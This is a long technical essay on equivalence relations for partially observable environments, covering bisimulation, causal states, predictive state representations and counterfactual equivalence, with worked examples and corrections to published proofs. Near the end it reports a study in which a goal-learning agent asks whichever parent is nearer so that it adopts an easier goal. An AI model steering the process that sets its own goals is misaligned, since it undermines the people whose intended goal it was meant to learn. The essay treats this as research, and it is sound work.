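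Trajectory equivalence then implies bisimulation. The distribution over one-step trajectories gives the probability of each reward and of moving to each state. If two states have the same probabilities for all of these, they also have the same probability of moving into any group of states.

The converse fails in an MDP with four states, s, s′, t and t′, and one action. Every move gives a reward of 1. State s moves to t or t′ with probability 1/2 each, s′ always moves to t′, and t and t′ each return to themselves. States t and t′ are bisimilar because both give a reward of 1 at every step, so s and s′ are bisimilar too. But a trajectory that begins with a move to t has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s′. Comparing trajectories that name states can therefore separate two identical parts of an MDP only because their states have different labels, which doesn't help to make the MDP smaller.

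Castro and colleagues then make the trajectories less detailed by grouping all states with the same immediate rewards and recording only which group the process enters at each step. This reverses the implication between the two equivalences. Bisimilar states are now always trajectory equivalent, but the converse does not always hold.

Their counterexample has the same structure as the coin boxes, but without a choice of action. From s, the process moves to t₁ or t₂ with probability 1/2 each. From t₁ it moves to a state where the reward is 1 forever, and from t₂ to one where the reward is 2 forever. From s′, the process always moves to t′, and then moves at random to either a state where the reward is 1 forever or one where it is 2 forever. In every case, the first move gives a reward of 0 and the second gives a reward of 1.

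The states t₁, t₂ and t′ have the same immediate reward, so a trajectory does not show which of them the process entered. From both s and s′, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1… or 0, 1, 2, 2…, each with probability 1/2, and the groups visited also match. Yet s and s′ are not bisimilar, because neither t₁ nor t₂ is bisimilar to t′.

Repeating the comparison with finer groups removes this gap. In the first pass, t₁, t₂ and t′ go into separate groups because they lead to the states with reward 2 with probability 0, 1 and 1/2 respectively. The second pass describes trajectories using these new groups, and it separates s from s′ because s moves to the groups of t₁ and t₂, while s′ moves to the group of t′.

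Castro and colleagues prove that when another pass would change nothing, the groups are exactly those of bisimulation. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) later defined bisimulation as this final grouping. No fixed number of passes is enough for every MDP, because a large enough version of the counterexample needs more.

Which test is stricter therefore depends on what counts as observable. Comparing trajectories is stricter than bisimulation when the trajectories include the name of every state, and looser when they include only reward groups. An agent's histories in a POMDP contain only the observations that bisimulation also compares, not state names or reward groups, so bisimulation of hidden states is the stricter test there.

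### Observations and next states must match together

A definition of bisimulation for POMDPs should require that matched states have the same joint probability of giving each observation and moving into each group. Requiring the observation probabilities and the move probabilities to match separately leaves out which observations go with which moves.

A counterexample from Castro and colleagues, with colours and tones replacing their abstract symbols, shows the difference. A machine with one action first flashes red or green, then plays either a high tone or a low tone forever. If it starts in state s, red always leads to the high tone and green to the low tone. If it starts in s′, red always leads to the low tone and green to the high tone. Both colours have probability 1/2 from either state.

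After the flash, the machine's state determines whether it will play the high tone or the low tone. We group the states that lead to the same tone, whichever colour preceded them.

| First step | Probability from s | Probability from s′ |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then into the high-tone group | 1/2 | 0 |
| Red, then into the low-tone group | 0 | 1/2 |
| Green, then into the high-tone group | 0 | 1/2 |
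| Green, then into the low-tone group | 1/2 | 0 |

Each colour and each group has probability 1/2 from both states, so s and s′ pass the two separate checks. But the history "red, high" has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s′, so an agent could tell the states apart in two steps. They fail the joint condition because every row of the table has unequal entries.

Castro and colleagues state the example for belief states, using a definition they call weak belief bisimulation. An agent that knows this machine's starting state is always certain of its current state, so the example also works for hidden states. They attribute the failure mainly to the timing of the observation. The agent receives it on entering a state, and the separate conditions do not account for it after that.

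The definition in *AI in a vat* has the same flaw. Rosas and colleagues model environments as transducers, machines that take an action, produce an output and update a hidden state. They define two ways of merging a transducer's states. Definition 4, of a reduction, requires merged states to have the same probability of each output and the same probability of moving into each group of merged states *given the output*. Definition 5, of a bisimulation, also requires the same output probabilities, but it sums the probability of moving into each group over all outputs and compares only the totals. Rosas and colleagues claim in Proposition 1 that the two definitions are equivalent.

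Definitions 4 and 5 do not agree for transducers in general. In the colour-and-tone machine, which is a transducer, merging s with s′ satisfies Definition 5 but violates Definition 4, because after red the machine is certainly in the high-tone group if it started in s and certainly not if it started in s′. The proof of Proposition 1 wrongly assumes that bisimilar states agree on their moves given the output, which Definition 5 does not guarantee.

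Definition 5 needs a small repair. It should compare the probability of moving into each group separately for each output, rather than adding over outputs. Merging bisimilar states then preserves the interface, as Rosas and colleagues intended.

Their definition is already correct for transducers whose output and next state are independent given the current state and action. The probability of producing an output and moving into a group is then the product of the two separate probabilities, so two states that match on both probabilities also match on the product. POMDPs as Rosas and colleagues define them belong to this class, because the observation depends on the state before the move. In the POMDPs of Castro and colleagues, the observation depends on the state after the move, so it carries information about the next state. The observation also carries this information in a transducer whose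 states are beliefs, because each new belief depends on the latest observation.

Pineau and colleagues used the joint condition in 2003. For each next state in a group, their stability test multiplies the probability of moving to that state by the probability of the observation there, then adds the products over the group.

When observations depend only on the state entered, another safe approach is to start refinement by grouping states that show the same thing on entry. The group entered then determines the observation probabilities, so it is enough to compare the probabilities of moving into each group. However, this can separate states with the same future. If the coin boxes had separate end states for a display of 1, a display of 0 and a blank, all three would show only blanks from then on. The joint condition would therefore merge them, but grouping by the display on entry would keep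 them apart.

### Other relations called bisimulation

The proof that bisimilar states give the same histories also relies on matching each action with itself. Researchers who check software against formal specifications sometimes drop this requirement. *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2023) allows an action in one state to match a different action in the other, as long as the resulting probabilities are the same. If we treat the displays as labels on the states entered, "heads" and "tails" are bisimilar under this definition, because L in one has the same effect as R in the other. An agent that presses L would still see 1 from "heads" and 0 from "tails".

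*Belief-State Engine* (2026) uses "POMDP bisimulation" for a relation based on how states are reached. Two states are bisimilar in this sense if they give the same observations on entry and every state is as likely to move to one as to the other. An agent's belief then assigns the two states equal probability after any history of at least one step, but they can have different futures. For example, "heads" and "tails" are bisimilar in this sense because the early-coin box enters each with probability 1/2 and shows a blank either way, yet the next press has opposite results in the two states.

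Work on learning in partially observable environments may also apply the usual forward-looking conditions to something other than hidden states. For example, *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) groups histories.

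## Merging histories instead of hidden states

The early-coin and late-coin boxes are not bisimilar because the early-coin box has two states, "heads" and "tails", that the agent cannot work out from its history. If the agent can compute a model's states from its history, as it can when the states are its beliefs, then bisimulation and history equivalence always agree, and the two boxes count as one environment.

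### Bisimilar beliefs

Castro and colleagues call two belief states trajectory equivalent if, for every fixed action sequence, they give every sequence of observations the same probability. With reward counted as part of the observation, two beliefs are strongly bisimilar if they meet two conditions for every action:

- They give each observation with the same probability.
- After each observation that can occur, the two updated beliefs are again strongly bisimilar.

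The second condition compares the updated beliefs separately for each observation, so it distinguishes the two starting states of the colour-and-tone machine, even though they satisfy the weak version of the definition.

Trajectory equivalent beliefs are always strongly bisimilar (Corollary 4.8 in the paper), and strongly bisimilar beliefs are always trajectory equivalent (Theorem 4.9). Both proofs can use the same equation. Let b′ be the belief that follows from b after action a and observation o, and let F be any sequence of later observations, given the later actions. Then

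Pr(o, then F | b) = Pr(o | a, b) × Pr(F | b′)

Suppose b and c are trajectory equivalent. Then the left side and the probability of o are the same for both. If o can occur, we can divide by its probability, so b′ and c′ also agree about F. This holds for every F, so b′ and c′ are trajectory equivalent too. Trajectory equivalence therefore meets both conditions of a strong bisimulation.

For the other direction, suppose b and c are strongly bisimilar and that strongly bisimilar beliefs agree about all futures of t − 1 steps. Both factors on the right are then the same for b and c, so b and c agree about all futures of t steps. Castro and colleagues omit this proof but say it is by induction on trajectory length.

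The argument works because an action and an observation lead from one belief to exactly one next belief, whereas they can lead from one hidden state to several. From the start of the early-coin box, pressing L and seeing a blank may lead to "heads" or "tails", so the left side of the equation becomes a sum over two next states. Two sums can be equal even when none of their terms match, as when "heads" and "tails" combined give the same probabilities as "middle". Castro and colleagues note that computer scientists already knew that trace equivalence and bisimulation coincide for deterministic automata.

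Each coin box has three belief states, and they match in order. In particular, the even split between "heads" and "tails" is strongly bisimilar to certainty of "middle".

### Why reward belongs inside the observation

Castro and colleagues' definition of strong bisimulation requires equal probabilities for each reward and for each observation, but not for each combination of the two. Theorem 4.9 is false under that definition.

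For a counterexample, take a machine with one action and three possible starting states, u, v and w:

| Start | Reward | Next colour |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | red |
| v | 0 | green |
| w | 1 or 0, probability 1/2 each | red or green, probability 1/2 each, independent of the reward |

After showing a colour, the machine gives a reward of 0 and a blank for ever. Suppose one agent's belief is split evenly between u and v, and another agent is certain of w. Under both beliefs, the reward is 1 with probability 1/2 and the colour is red with probability 1/2. After seeing red, both agents are certain that the machine is in its red state, and likewise for green. The beliefs therefore meet every condition in the paper's definition. But a reward of 1 followed by red has probability 1/2 under the even split and 1/4 under w.

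The mistake is in Lemma 4.4, which multiplies the probability of the reward by the probability of the observation. This is valid only if the two are independent given the belief, and they can be dependent when the belief is spread over several states. Corollary 4.8 still holds, because summing the trajectory probabilities over all possible first rewards removes the reward from the equation.

If the reward is part of the observation, "1 and red" is a single observation, so the definition compares its probability directly. The agent also updates its belief on the reward, as it should, since a reward of 1 rules out v.

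### Causal states

Beliefs still depend on a choice of hidden states. We can avoid that choice by starting from histories. Rosas and colleagues observe that the complete history is always a valid state for a model, because it determines the probabilities of the next observation, and the next history is the old one with an action and an observation added. They compare this model to Funes, Borges's character who cannot forget anything.

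Such a model has far too many states, but many of them are bisimilar. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same observation probabilities for every sequence of future actions. Histories update deterministically, as beliefs do, so the proof above also shows that two histories are bisimilar exactly when they belong to the same causal state. The causal states are therefore the equivalence classes of the largest bisimulation on histories.

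The epsilon-transducer is the model with these groups as its states. For the coin boxes it is:

| Causal state | Button | Display | Next causal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No presses yet | L or R | blank | one press |
| One press | L or R | 1 or 0, probability 1/2 each | two or more presses |
| Two or more presses | L or R | blank | two or more presses |

This is the late-coin box with new names for its states. The early-coin box yields the same table because the construction uses only the probabilities of histories, which are the same for both boxes. In general, two environments are history equivalent exactly when they have the same epsilon-transducer with the same starting state.

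The word "causal" can mislead, because causal states contain only information that helps an agent predict. In the early-coin box, the coin causes the second display, but no causal state records how the coin landed.

The construction comes from computational mechanics, which measures the structure of a random process by how much of its past you need to remember to predict it. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended it from processes that only produce output to channels, which turn inputs into outputs. For an agent, the inputs are actions and the outputs are observations. Their definition compares infinite pasts and assumes that the channel's behaviour does not depend on absolute time. The coin boxes break this assumption because they start fresh and then run down. Rosas and colleagues begin with an empty history, so their version covers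 the boxes.

An agent may be unable to identify the current causal state from a short memory of recent events, even when there are few causal states. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels has two states, "even" and "odd". In the even state it copies its input, and in the odd state it outputs 0 or 1 at random. An input of 0 always sends it to the even state, and an input of 1 switches it to the other state. An agent can track the state with one bit of memory. But if it remembers only the last hundred inputs and outputs, and all of them are 1, it cannot tell which state the channel is in, because that depends on when the run of 1s in the input began.

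Barnett and Crutchfield also measure memory by the entropy of the causal states, which is low if the channel spends most of its time in a few of them. This entropy depends on the inputs. For example, one channel with two causal states needs no memory when every input is 1, because it stays in a single state, but it needs one bit when the inputs are fair coin flips. An agent's policy can therefore change how much memory a model uses on average, though it doesn't change which histories are equivalent.

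### Every predictive model reduces to the causal states

Rosas and colleagues call a model predictive if its state carries no information about future observations beyond what the history provides. Models whose states are beliefs are predictive, and so is the late-coin box, whose state depends only on the number of presses. The early-coin box is not predictive, because its state "heads" reveals what L will show next, which the history does not.

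They prove in Theorem 3 that merging all the bisimilar states of any predictive model gives the epsilon-transducer. Their proof uses entropy, but there is a more direct one.

Suppose the model can be in state s after history h. Because the model is predictive, future observations have the same probabilities given both s and h as they do given h alone. They also have the same probabilities given s alone, because the earlier history is irrelevant once the model's state is known. So every history that can lead to s gives the same probabilities for future observations as s does, and all those histories belong to one causal state. We can then group the model's states by causal state.

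This grouping is a bisimulation. States in a group have the same future, so they give each observation with the same probability. After a given action and observation, the model may move to any of several states, but these all have the future of the extended history, so they are in one group. That group is the same whichever state in the original group the model started from. No bisimulation can merge states from different groups, since bisimilar states always have the same future.

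Every causal state corresponds to at least one state of the predictive model, so no predictive model has fewer states than the epsilon-transducer (Corollary 2 in the paper). Both results require the repaired version of the paper's Definition 5, which matches observations and next states jointly.

Bisimulation leaves the early-coin box's four hidden states separate. Theorem 3 does not cover these states because they are not predictive. Replacing them with beliefs gives a predictive model with three states.

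In larger environments, the difference can be very large. Rosas and colleagues imagine a robot with a deck of 13 cards, which have 13! possible orders, or about 6 billion. The robot can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. They estimate that it needs about 13² causal states, because only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle matter. That is true until the robot has gone through the whole deck. The cards then repeat in the same order, so the robot can predict each colour if it remembers the sequence. There are about 16,000 colour sequences of up to 13 cards, so there are more causal states than they estimate, but still far fewer than the 6 billion possible orders.

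### Predictions in place of states

A predictive state representation describes each causal state by its predictions instead of by a name. Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in the early 2000s. A test is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction after a history is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions.

We can arrange the predictions in a matrix with one row for each history that can occur and one column for each test. Histories in the same causal state have identical rows, so the coin boxes have only three different rows. Four of the columns are:

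| History | (empty test) | L, 1 | L, blank, L, blank | L, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No presses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One press | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more presses | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every column after the third is a weighted sum of the first three. For example, the last column is the first minus twice the second. None of the first three is a weighted sum of the other two, so the matrix has three independent columns, which means its rank is 3.

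Core tests are tests whose columns generate all the others. The empty test always has probability 1, so here the agent only has to store x, its prediction for "L, 1", and y, its prediction for "L, blank, L, blank". Two histories have the same x and y exactly when they are in the same causal state.

The agent can update these numbers without referring to hidden states. After an action and an observation, it computes the new prediction for a test by dividing the old prediction for the whole sequence (action, observation, then test) by the old prediction for the action and observation alone. Both old predictions are weighted sums of core predictions. For example, "L, blank" has prediction 1 − 2x, and "L, blank, L, 1" has prediction 1/2 − x − y/2. At the start, x and y are both 0, so the first prediction is 1 and the second is 1/2. After the agent presses L and sees a blank, its new x is 1/2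 divided by 1, which is 1/2.

Littman, Sutton and Singh showed that a POMDP never needs more core tests than it has hidden states. The bound holds because each entry of the matrix is a sum over hidden states, where each term multiplies the probability of the state given the history by the probability of the test given the state. A matrix formed this way from n states has rank at most n. Castro and colleagues cite this result as a possible route to checking trajectory equivalence efficiently.

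### How small a model can be

The rank gives a lower limit on the number of hidden states, and the causal states give an upper limit, since the epsilon-transducer is itself a model with hidden states:

rank ≤ fewest possible hidden states ≤ number of causal states

For the coin boxes, the rank and the number of causal states are both 3, so no model of this environment can be smaller than the late-coin box.

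The early-coin box is a counterexample to Theorem 1 of Rosas and colleagues, which offers another test of minimality. A model's canonical dimension is the number of independent vectors that the test for history equivalence finds for it. According to the theorem, if the canonical dimension equals the number of hidden states, no model with fewer states generates the same interface. The early-coin box has four states and a canonical dimension of 4, but the late-coin box generates the same interface with three states.

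The canonical dimension does not depend on the starting distribution. "Heads" and "tails" add two dimensions because they have different futures, although an agent that starts at "start" always gives them equal probability. The rank of the history-by-test matrix does depend on the starting distribution, because the matrix has rows only for histories that can occur from it.

For a proof, Rosas and colleagues cite a corollary in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata* (Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann, 2021), but it establishes only the weaker result that no two states are equivalent if the canonical dimension equals the number of states. The automata in that work have no starting distribution, and two of them count as equivalent only if every distribution over the states of one has a counterpart in the other with the same future.

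Theorem 1 is true under that stricter notion of equivalence. The coin boxes are not equivalent in this sense, so they are no longer a counterexample. "Heads" always shows 1 after L, but no distribution over the late-coin box's states does. If we applied Cakir and colleagues' method to a single automaton containing all seven states of both boxes, it would merge the two start states and the two end states, then delete "middle" because it is equivalent to an even mixture of "heads" and "tails", leaving the early-coin box. The smallest model therefore depends on whether it must reproduce the behavior from one starting point or from all of them. An agent that always begins at "start" needs only the three states of the late-coin box.

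A model can also have far more causal states than hidden states. Rosas and colleagues mention that a finite model can have infinitely many. The pump whose operator listens for an alarm is a simple example with two hidden states. If p is the operator's current probability that the pump is sound, the probability of an alarm on the next run is 0.9 − 0.6p. Different beliefs therefore give different predictions, so each belief the operator can reach is a separate causal state.

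There are infinitely many of these beliefs. The operator starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the pump is worn, and each alarm multiplies the current odds by 12 and adds 3. A run of alarms therefore gives odds of 0.25, 6, 75, 903 and so on, without ever repeating:

| Alarms in a row | Probability that the pump is sound | Probability of an alarm on the next run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.814 |
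| 2 | 0.013 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

The epsilon-transducer is the smallest predictive model of the pump, but it has too many states to list. The operator can still track the current state with a single number, the probability of an alarm on the next run. The history-by-test matrix has rank 2, with the empty test and "run, alarm" as core tests.

In an environment like this, a finite predictive model has to merge some histories whose futures differ slightly. This is one reason to learn approximate states from data.

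### Negative probabilities and their cost

Sometimes even the smallest model with ordinary hidden states is larger than the rank. Suppose a box with buttons L and R shows red, yellow, green or blue on the first press, with probability 1/4 each. The colour then determines the second display, and after that the box shows only blanks:

| Colour shown | Second display after L | Second display after R |
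|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary model needs six states: a start, an end and one for each colour. No two colours can share a state, because any two give opposite results for at least one button. But the rank is only 5, because the predictions after blue equal those after red, minus those after yellow, plus those after green. For L, this gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and for R it gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1.

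Rosas and colleagues define generalised transducers, which can use this kind of redundancy. These transducers can have negative matrix entries and negative state weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. A five-state model can then represent "blue" as red with weight 1, yellow with weight −1 and green with weight 1. The probabilities of all observations still lie between 0 and 1.

By their Theorem 2, a generalised transducer can always be reduced to fewer states if its canonical dimension is smaller than its number of states, and they give a reduction method based on standard matrix algebra. Like Theorem 1, this method detects only redundancy among the states' futures, so it leaves the early-coin box at four states. Reaching the rank also requires removing combinations of states that cannot arise from the starting distribution. In the early-coin box, this step replaces "heads" and "tails"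 with their even mixture and produces the late-coin box.

The smaller model is harder to interpret. In an ordinary model, one can simulate a run by drawing a hidden state at each step, and the drawn states show what happened inside the environment. This isn't possible if a state has probability −1, because the weights on the hidden states then don't describe any situation the environment could be in. One can still calculate the probability of each observation and draw the observations one at a time, so an agent could interact with the simulation.

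Rosas and colleagues therefore see a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. They suggest using a model with as few states as possible, with negative weights if necessary, to test an AI agent in a simulated world as efficiently as possible. They recommend the epsilon-transducer for studying what the agent could learn about its world, because it keeps exactly the information from the history that helps with prediction.

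A third job is to find out what led to a bad outcome, which requires reasoning backwards from later observations to earlier states. For this purpose, the four-state early-coin box may be better than its three-state equivalent, even though no agent could distinguish them. If the agent presses L twice and sees a 1, someone using the four-state model can infer that the coin had landed heads before the second press. The three-state model has no coin at that stage, so someone using it can infer only that the box was in "middle".

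Some models cannot run backwards as ordinary models. Rosas and colleagues give the example of a channel that repeats each action one step later. In reverse, each observation would come before the action that determines it. One can still infer the probabilities of past states from a complete record of the run.

### Quantum memory

The size of the smallest model also depends on the kind of physical memory it uses. In *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026) constructed an environment that no model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can reproduce, but that a model with a very small quantum memory can.

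The environment is a clock with a hidden lifetime. If the agent keeps waiting, the clock ticks that many times, breaks, and starts again with a new random lifetime. The agent can also reset the clock itself, or bet on whether the next step will be a tick, after which the clock resets. For ℓ ≥ 1, a lifetime of ℓ ticks has probability

λ^ℓ × sin²(ℓα/2)

where λ is at most 1/2 and α is not a rational multiple of π. The probability of another tick then rises and falls as the clock ages, but never settles into a repeating cycle. A finite classical model has to settle into one, because each tick applies the same update to its finite memory.

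This environment nevertheless has rank at most 4. At every age, the distribution of the remaining lifetime is a weighted sum of the same four sequences: λ^ℓ, λ^ℓ cos(ℓα), λ^ℓ sin(ℓα), and a sequence that is zero except at ℓ = 0. A generalised transducer can therefore represent the environment with four states, while an ordinary model needs infinitely many.

Lumbreras and colleagues reproduce the clock exactly with one qutrit, a quantum system with three perfectly distinguishable states. Each tick rotates the qutrit by the same angle, so its state records the clock's age and never repeats. The qutrit is a physical memory that can run step by step and produce observations with the right probabilities, unlike a model with negative weights.

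They also prove that finite classical models assign wrong values to actions in this environment, and that the average error stays above a fixed amount however large the memory is. However, they take this average along a single endless run of ticks, and long runs are very rare. In their numerical example λ is 0.4, so fewer than two lifetimes in 100 million reach 20 ticks. The larger classical models they fitted matched the clock up to later ages, so their errors occurred in ever rarer histories. An ordinary computer could also reproduce the clock's behaviour by counting ticks, if its counter had no upper limit.

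## Checking whether copies of the agent could tell the difference

An agent cannot tell the early-coin box from the late-coin box, because it presses only one button at the second step and never sees what the other button would have shown. Two copies of the agent could sometimes tell if they faced the same box with the same chance events and then compared their displays.

Suppose both copies press L first, and then one presses L and the other R. In the early-coin box, both copies face the same hidden coin, and the two buttons always give opposite results for it, so the second displays differ with probability 1. In the late-coin box, the coin has not landed when the copies choose different buttons. If each button gets its own flip, the displays differ with probability 1/2. A single trial with matching displays would therefore rule out the early-coin box.

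Armstrong calls the stricter relation behind this test counterfactual equivalence, since it concerns what the agent would have seen had it acted differently.

### Sharing one draw of the randomness

To define what copies share, Armstrong settles every chance event in advance. We draw a start state, a next state for each combination of state, action and turn, and an observation for each combination of state and turn. All the draws are independent and use the environment's own probabilities. Armstrong calls the resulting list a deterministic environment policy.

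A single agent uses each entry in the list at most once, so it sees the same probabilities as before. Several agents share an environment if they all use the same list. Two copies that take the same action in the same state on the same turn then get the same result. If their states or actions differ, they use separate, independent entries.

Let μ(d) be the probability of list d in environment μ. If n copies follow policies π₁ to πₙ, the probability that they see histories h₁ to hₙ is

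Σ_d μ(d) × P(h₁ | d, π₁) × … × P(hₙ | d, πₙ)

Two environments are counterfactually equivalent for m turns if this sum is the same in both for every choice of policies and histories of at most m steps. They are counterfactually equivalent if this holds for every m. With one copy, the sum is the ordinary probability of a history, so counterfactual equivalence implies history equivalence.

Fixed action sequences are again enough for the test, because the policies' factors separate out as they did for one agent. Each list determines the observations that every action sequence would produce. We can send one copy down every sequence, so two environments pass exactly when they give each complete table of responses the same probability. After a first press of L, the coin boxes give the possible responses different probabilities:

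| Second display if L | Second display if R | Early-coin box | Late-coin box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

### Armstrong's three environments

Armstrong's own examples are abstract, but they fit the child who asks one parent for career advice. The child gets each answer with probability 1/2 in all three versions, so they are history equivalent:

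| Environment | Mother | Father | Probability of "banker" from her and "doctor" from him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided parents | flips a coin when the child asks | flips a coin when the child asks | 1/4 |
| Decided mother | flipped a coin beforehand | flips a coin when the child asks | 1/4 |
| Agreeing parents | follows a coin they flipped beforehand | follows the same coin | 0 |

If one copy of the child asks the mother and another asks the father, they can get different answers from the undecided parents but never from the agreeing parents, so these two environments are not counterfactually equivalent. The undecided parents and the decided mother are counterfactually equivalent, because the mother's coin is still independent of the father's when it is flipped earlier.

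Counterfactual equivalence ignores when a coin lands. The two coin boxes fail the test because the early-coin box uses one coin for both buttons. If it had a separate hidden coin for each button, it would be counterfactually equivalent to the late-coin box, even though both coins landed before the first press.

### Moving all the randomness to the start

The box with two hidden coins is an example of Armstrong's main theorem. For any POMDP and any finite number of turns, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP whose only randomness is in its start state.

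The proof builds each new state from three parts: a state of the original environment, a complete list d of settled chance events, and a turn counter. The new environment draws d at the start with probability μ(d), then looks up every move and observation in it. Copies with the same start state use the same list, so their joint probabilities are the same as in the original.

This construction can produce a huge number of states. The example of the undecided parents has 5 states (the start and four possible answers) and 2 actions, so it has 10 state-action pairs. Even for one turn, there are 5 × 5¹⁰ lists, and combining each with 5 states and 2 counter values gives 488,281,250 states. But only four of the lists have nonzero probability, and Armstrong builds an equivalent environment by hand with 8 states, made up of four starting states (one for each pair of answers) and four end states.

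The number of states grows with the number of turns. Armstrong describes the limit as having countably many states, but some environments need more. One example is a box that shows a fresh coin flip at every step. Every endless history of this box has probability zero, but if there were only countably many start states, at least one would have positive probability, and so would the endless history it produces.

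*PEGASUS* (2013) used an earlier construction that also moves the randomness to the start. It attaches a list of random numbers to the start state and feeds one number into a deterministic simulator at each step. This preserves what each policy would experience, which is enough to search for good policies. It may not preserve how one copy's observations relate to another's, because copies that take different actions use the same number. For example, if a simulator of the late-coin box shows 1 whenever the number is below 1/2, regardless of which button is pressed, the copies' displays always match.

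### Learning a fact fixed at the start

An agent that knows a deterministic environment can learn only one thing in it, which is where it started. Armstrong calls a quantity a pure learning process if it has the form

P(h) = Σₛ pₛ × Pr(start state = s | h)

in some deterministic, counterfactually equivalent environment, where each pₛ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If pₛ is 1 for the starts in which the mother would say "banker" and 0 for the others, P(h) is the child's probability that she would say it. He proves that every such deterministic environment gives the same pure learning processes, so the version with 8 states serves as well as the one with 488 million.

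The agent can therefore "learn a fact fixed at the start" even if the original environment settles that fact later, provided the agent's own choice does not change it. For example, a father who flips a coin when the child asks is equivalent to one who has his answer ready.

*Uninfluenceable agents* applies this test to an agent that is learning its own goal. The agent can wait for a human to confirm the correct reward function, or it can choose one at random. Either way, each reward function has probability 1/2. If only the human's answer counts, an equivalent environment can fix that answer at the start. If the random choice counts too, no equivalent environment can fix the reward function at the start, because the start state would have to make the random choice agree with the human's answer.

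Commenters on that post disagreed about whether human values are facts of this kind. One suggested that people construct their long-term values through reflection, so the values don't exist at the start. Another replied that the values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. Under Armstrong's definition, forming late doesn't by itself disqualify them. But an agent's actions might affect what people come to value, and then the start state fixes a different answer for each course of action.

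Armstrong and colleagues used a small grid world to measure what can go wrong. Reaching the banker's goal added 10 points, reaching the doctor's added 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. The agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. The mother's answer was the correct one, but the father stood nearer. When the two answers were independent, the agent learned to ask the father. Its expected score was 5.2 under the goal it adopted but 2.45 under the goal the mother would have named. An agent that aimed at what the mother would say walked to her and scored 5.0. When the parents always agreed, both agents asked the father and scored 5.2.

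### Neither relation implies the other

Counterfactual equivalence and bisimulation both imply history equivalence, but neither implies the other.

The undecided-parents and decided-mother environments are counterfactually equivalent but not bisimilar. In the decided-mother environment, the mother says "banker" with probability 1 or 0, depending on the start state. In the only start state of the undecided-parents environment, she says it with probability 1/2, so that state has no match in the decided-mother environment.

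The late-coin box and the recording box show the converse. The recording box is bisimilar to the late-coin box, but it records which button was pressed first, so it has two duplicate "middle" states. If two copies of the agent press different buttons first and then both press L, their displays always match in the late-coin box, because the copies are in the same state and share an entry in the list. In the recording box the copies are in different states, so they get independent flips and their displays match only half the time.

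| Pair of environments | History equivalent | Counterfactually equivalent | Bisimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-coin and late-coin boxes | yes | no | no |
| Undecided parents and decided mother | yes | yes | no |
| Late-coin box and recording box | yes | no | yes |

Bisimulation compares the probabilities of moves out of each state but does not account for whether chance events in different states are connected. Merging duplicate states, which is harmless for any single agent, can create such a connection.

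### Why experiments leave counterfactuals open

The same gap appears in the theory of causation. In a structural causal model, each variable is a deterministic function of other variables and background noise. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished three kinds of question about such a model: what one would observe, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened if something had been different. Fixed action sequences are interventions, so history equivalence covers questions about interventions but not questions about what would have happened.

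*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) adapts an example of Pearl's in which half of all patients recover, with or without a treatment. In one model, a hidden coin flip decides who recovers and the treatment does nothing. In another, a patient whose coin lands heads recovers only if treated, and a patient whose coin lands tails recovers only if untreated. No trial can tell the models apart. But if a treated patient dies, the probability that the patient would have lived without treatment is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

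If treatment corresponds to pressing button L, the model in which treatment matters is the early-coin box. The other model is a box that flips one coin and shows the result whichever button the agent presses. These two boxes and the late-coin box have identical histories, but they differ in the probability that copies pressing different buttons get different displays. That probability is 1 for the early-coin box, 0 for the box that ignores the button, and 1/2 for the late-coin box under Armstrong's definition.

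Bareinboim and colleagues prove that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that the effects of its interventions determine all its counterfactuals is zero. The exceptions include models in which the action completely determines the outcome.

*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the practical reason, which is that nobody can both treat and not treat the same person. Researchers can get around this only by making assumptions. For example, if we assume the treatment never hurts anyone, equal recovery rates with and without it imply that it never helps anyone either. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) accordingly lists this kind of claim among assumptions, not among the trials a researcher could run.

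Knowing an MDP completely does not help, as Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show with four possible next states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after action a | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after action a′ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

One way to simulate the MDP is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into intervals of these lengths and pick a random point on it. Suppose the agent took a and reached state 2. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so a′ would have led to state 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, a′ would have led to state 4 for the same point. Both simulators have the right probabilities for both actions.

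### Goals that depend on what would have happened

These differences can matter, depending on the agent's goal. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is the same.

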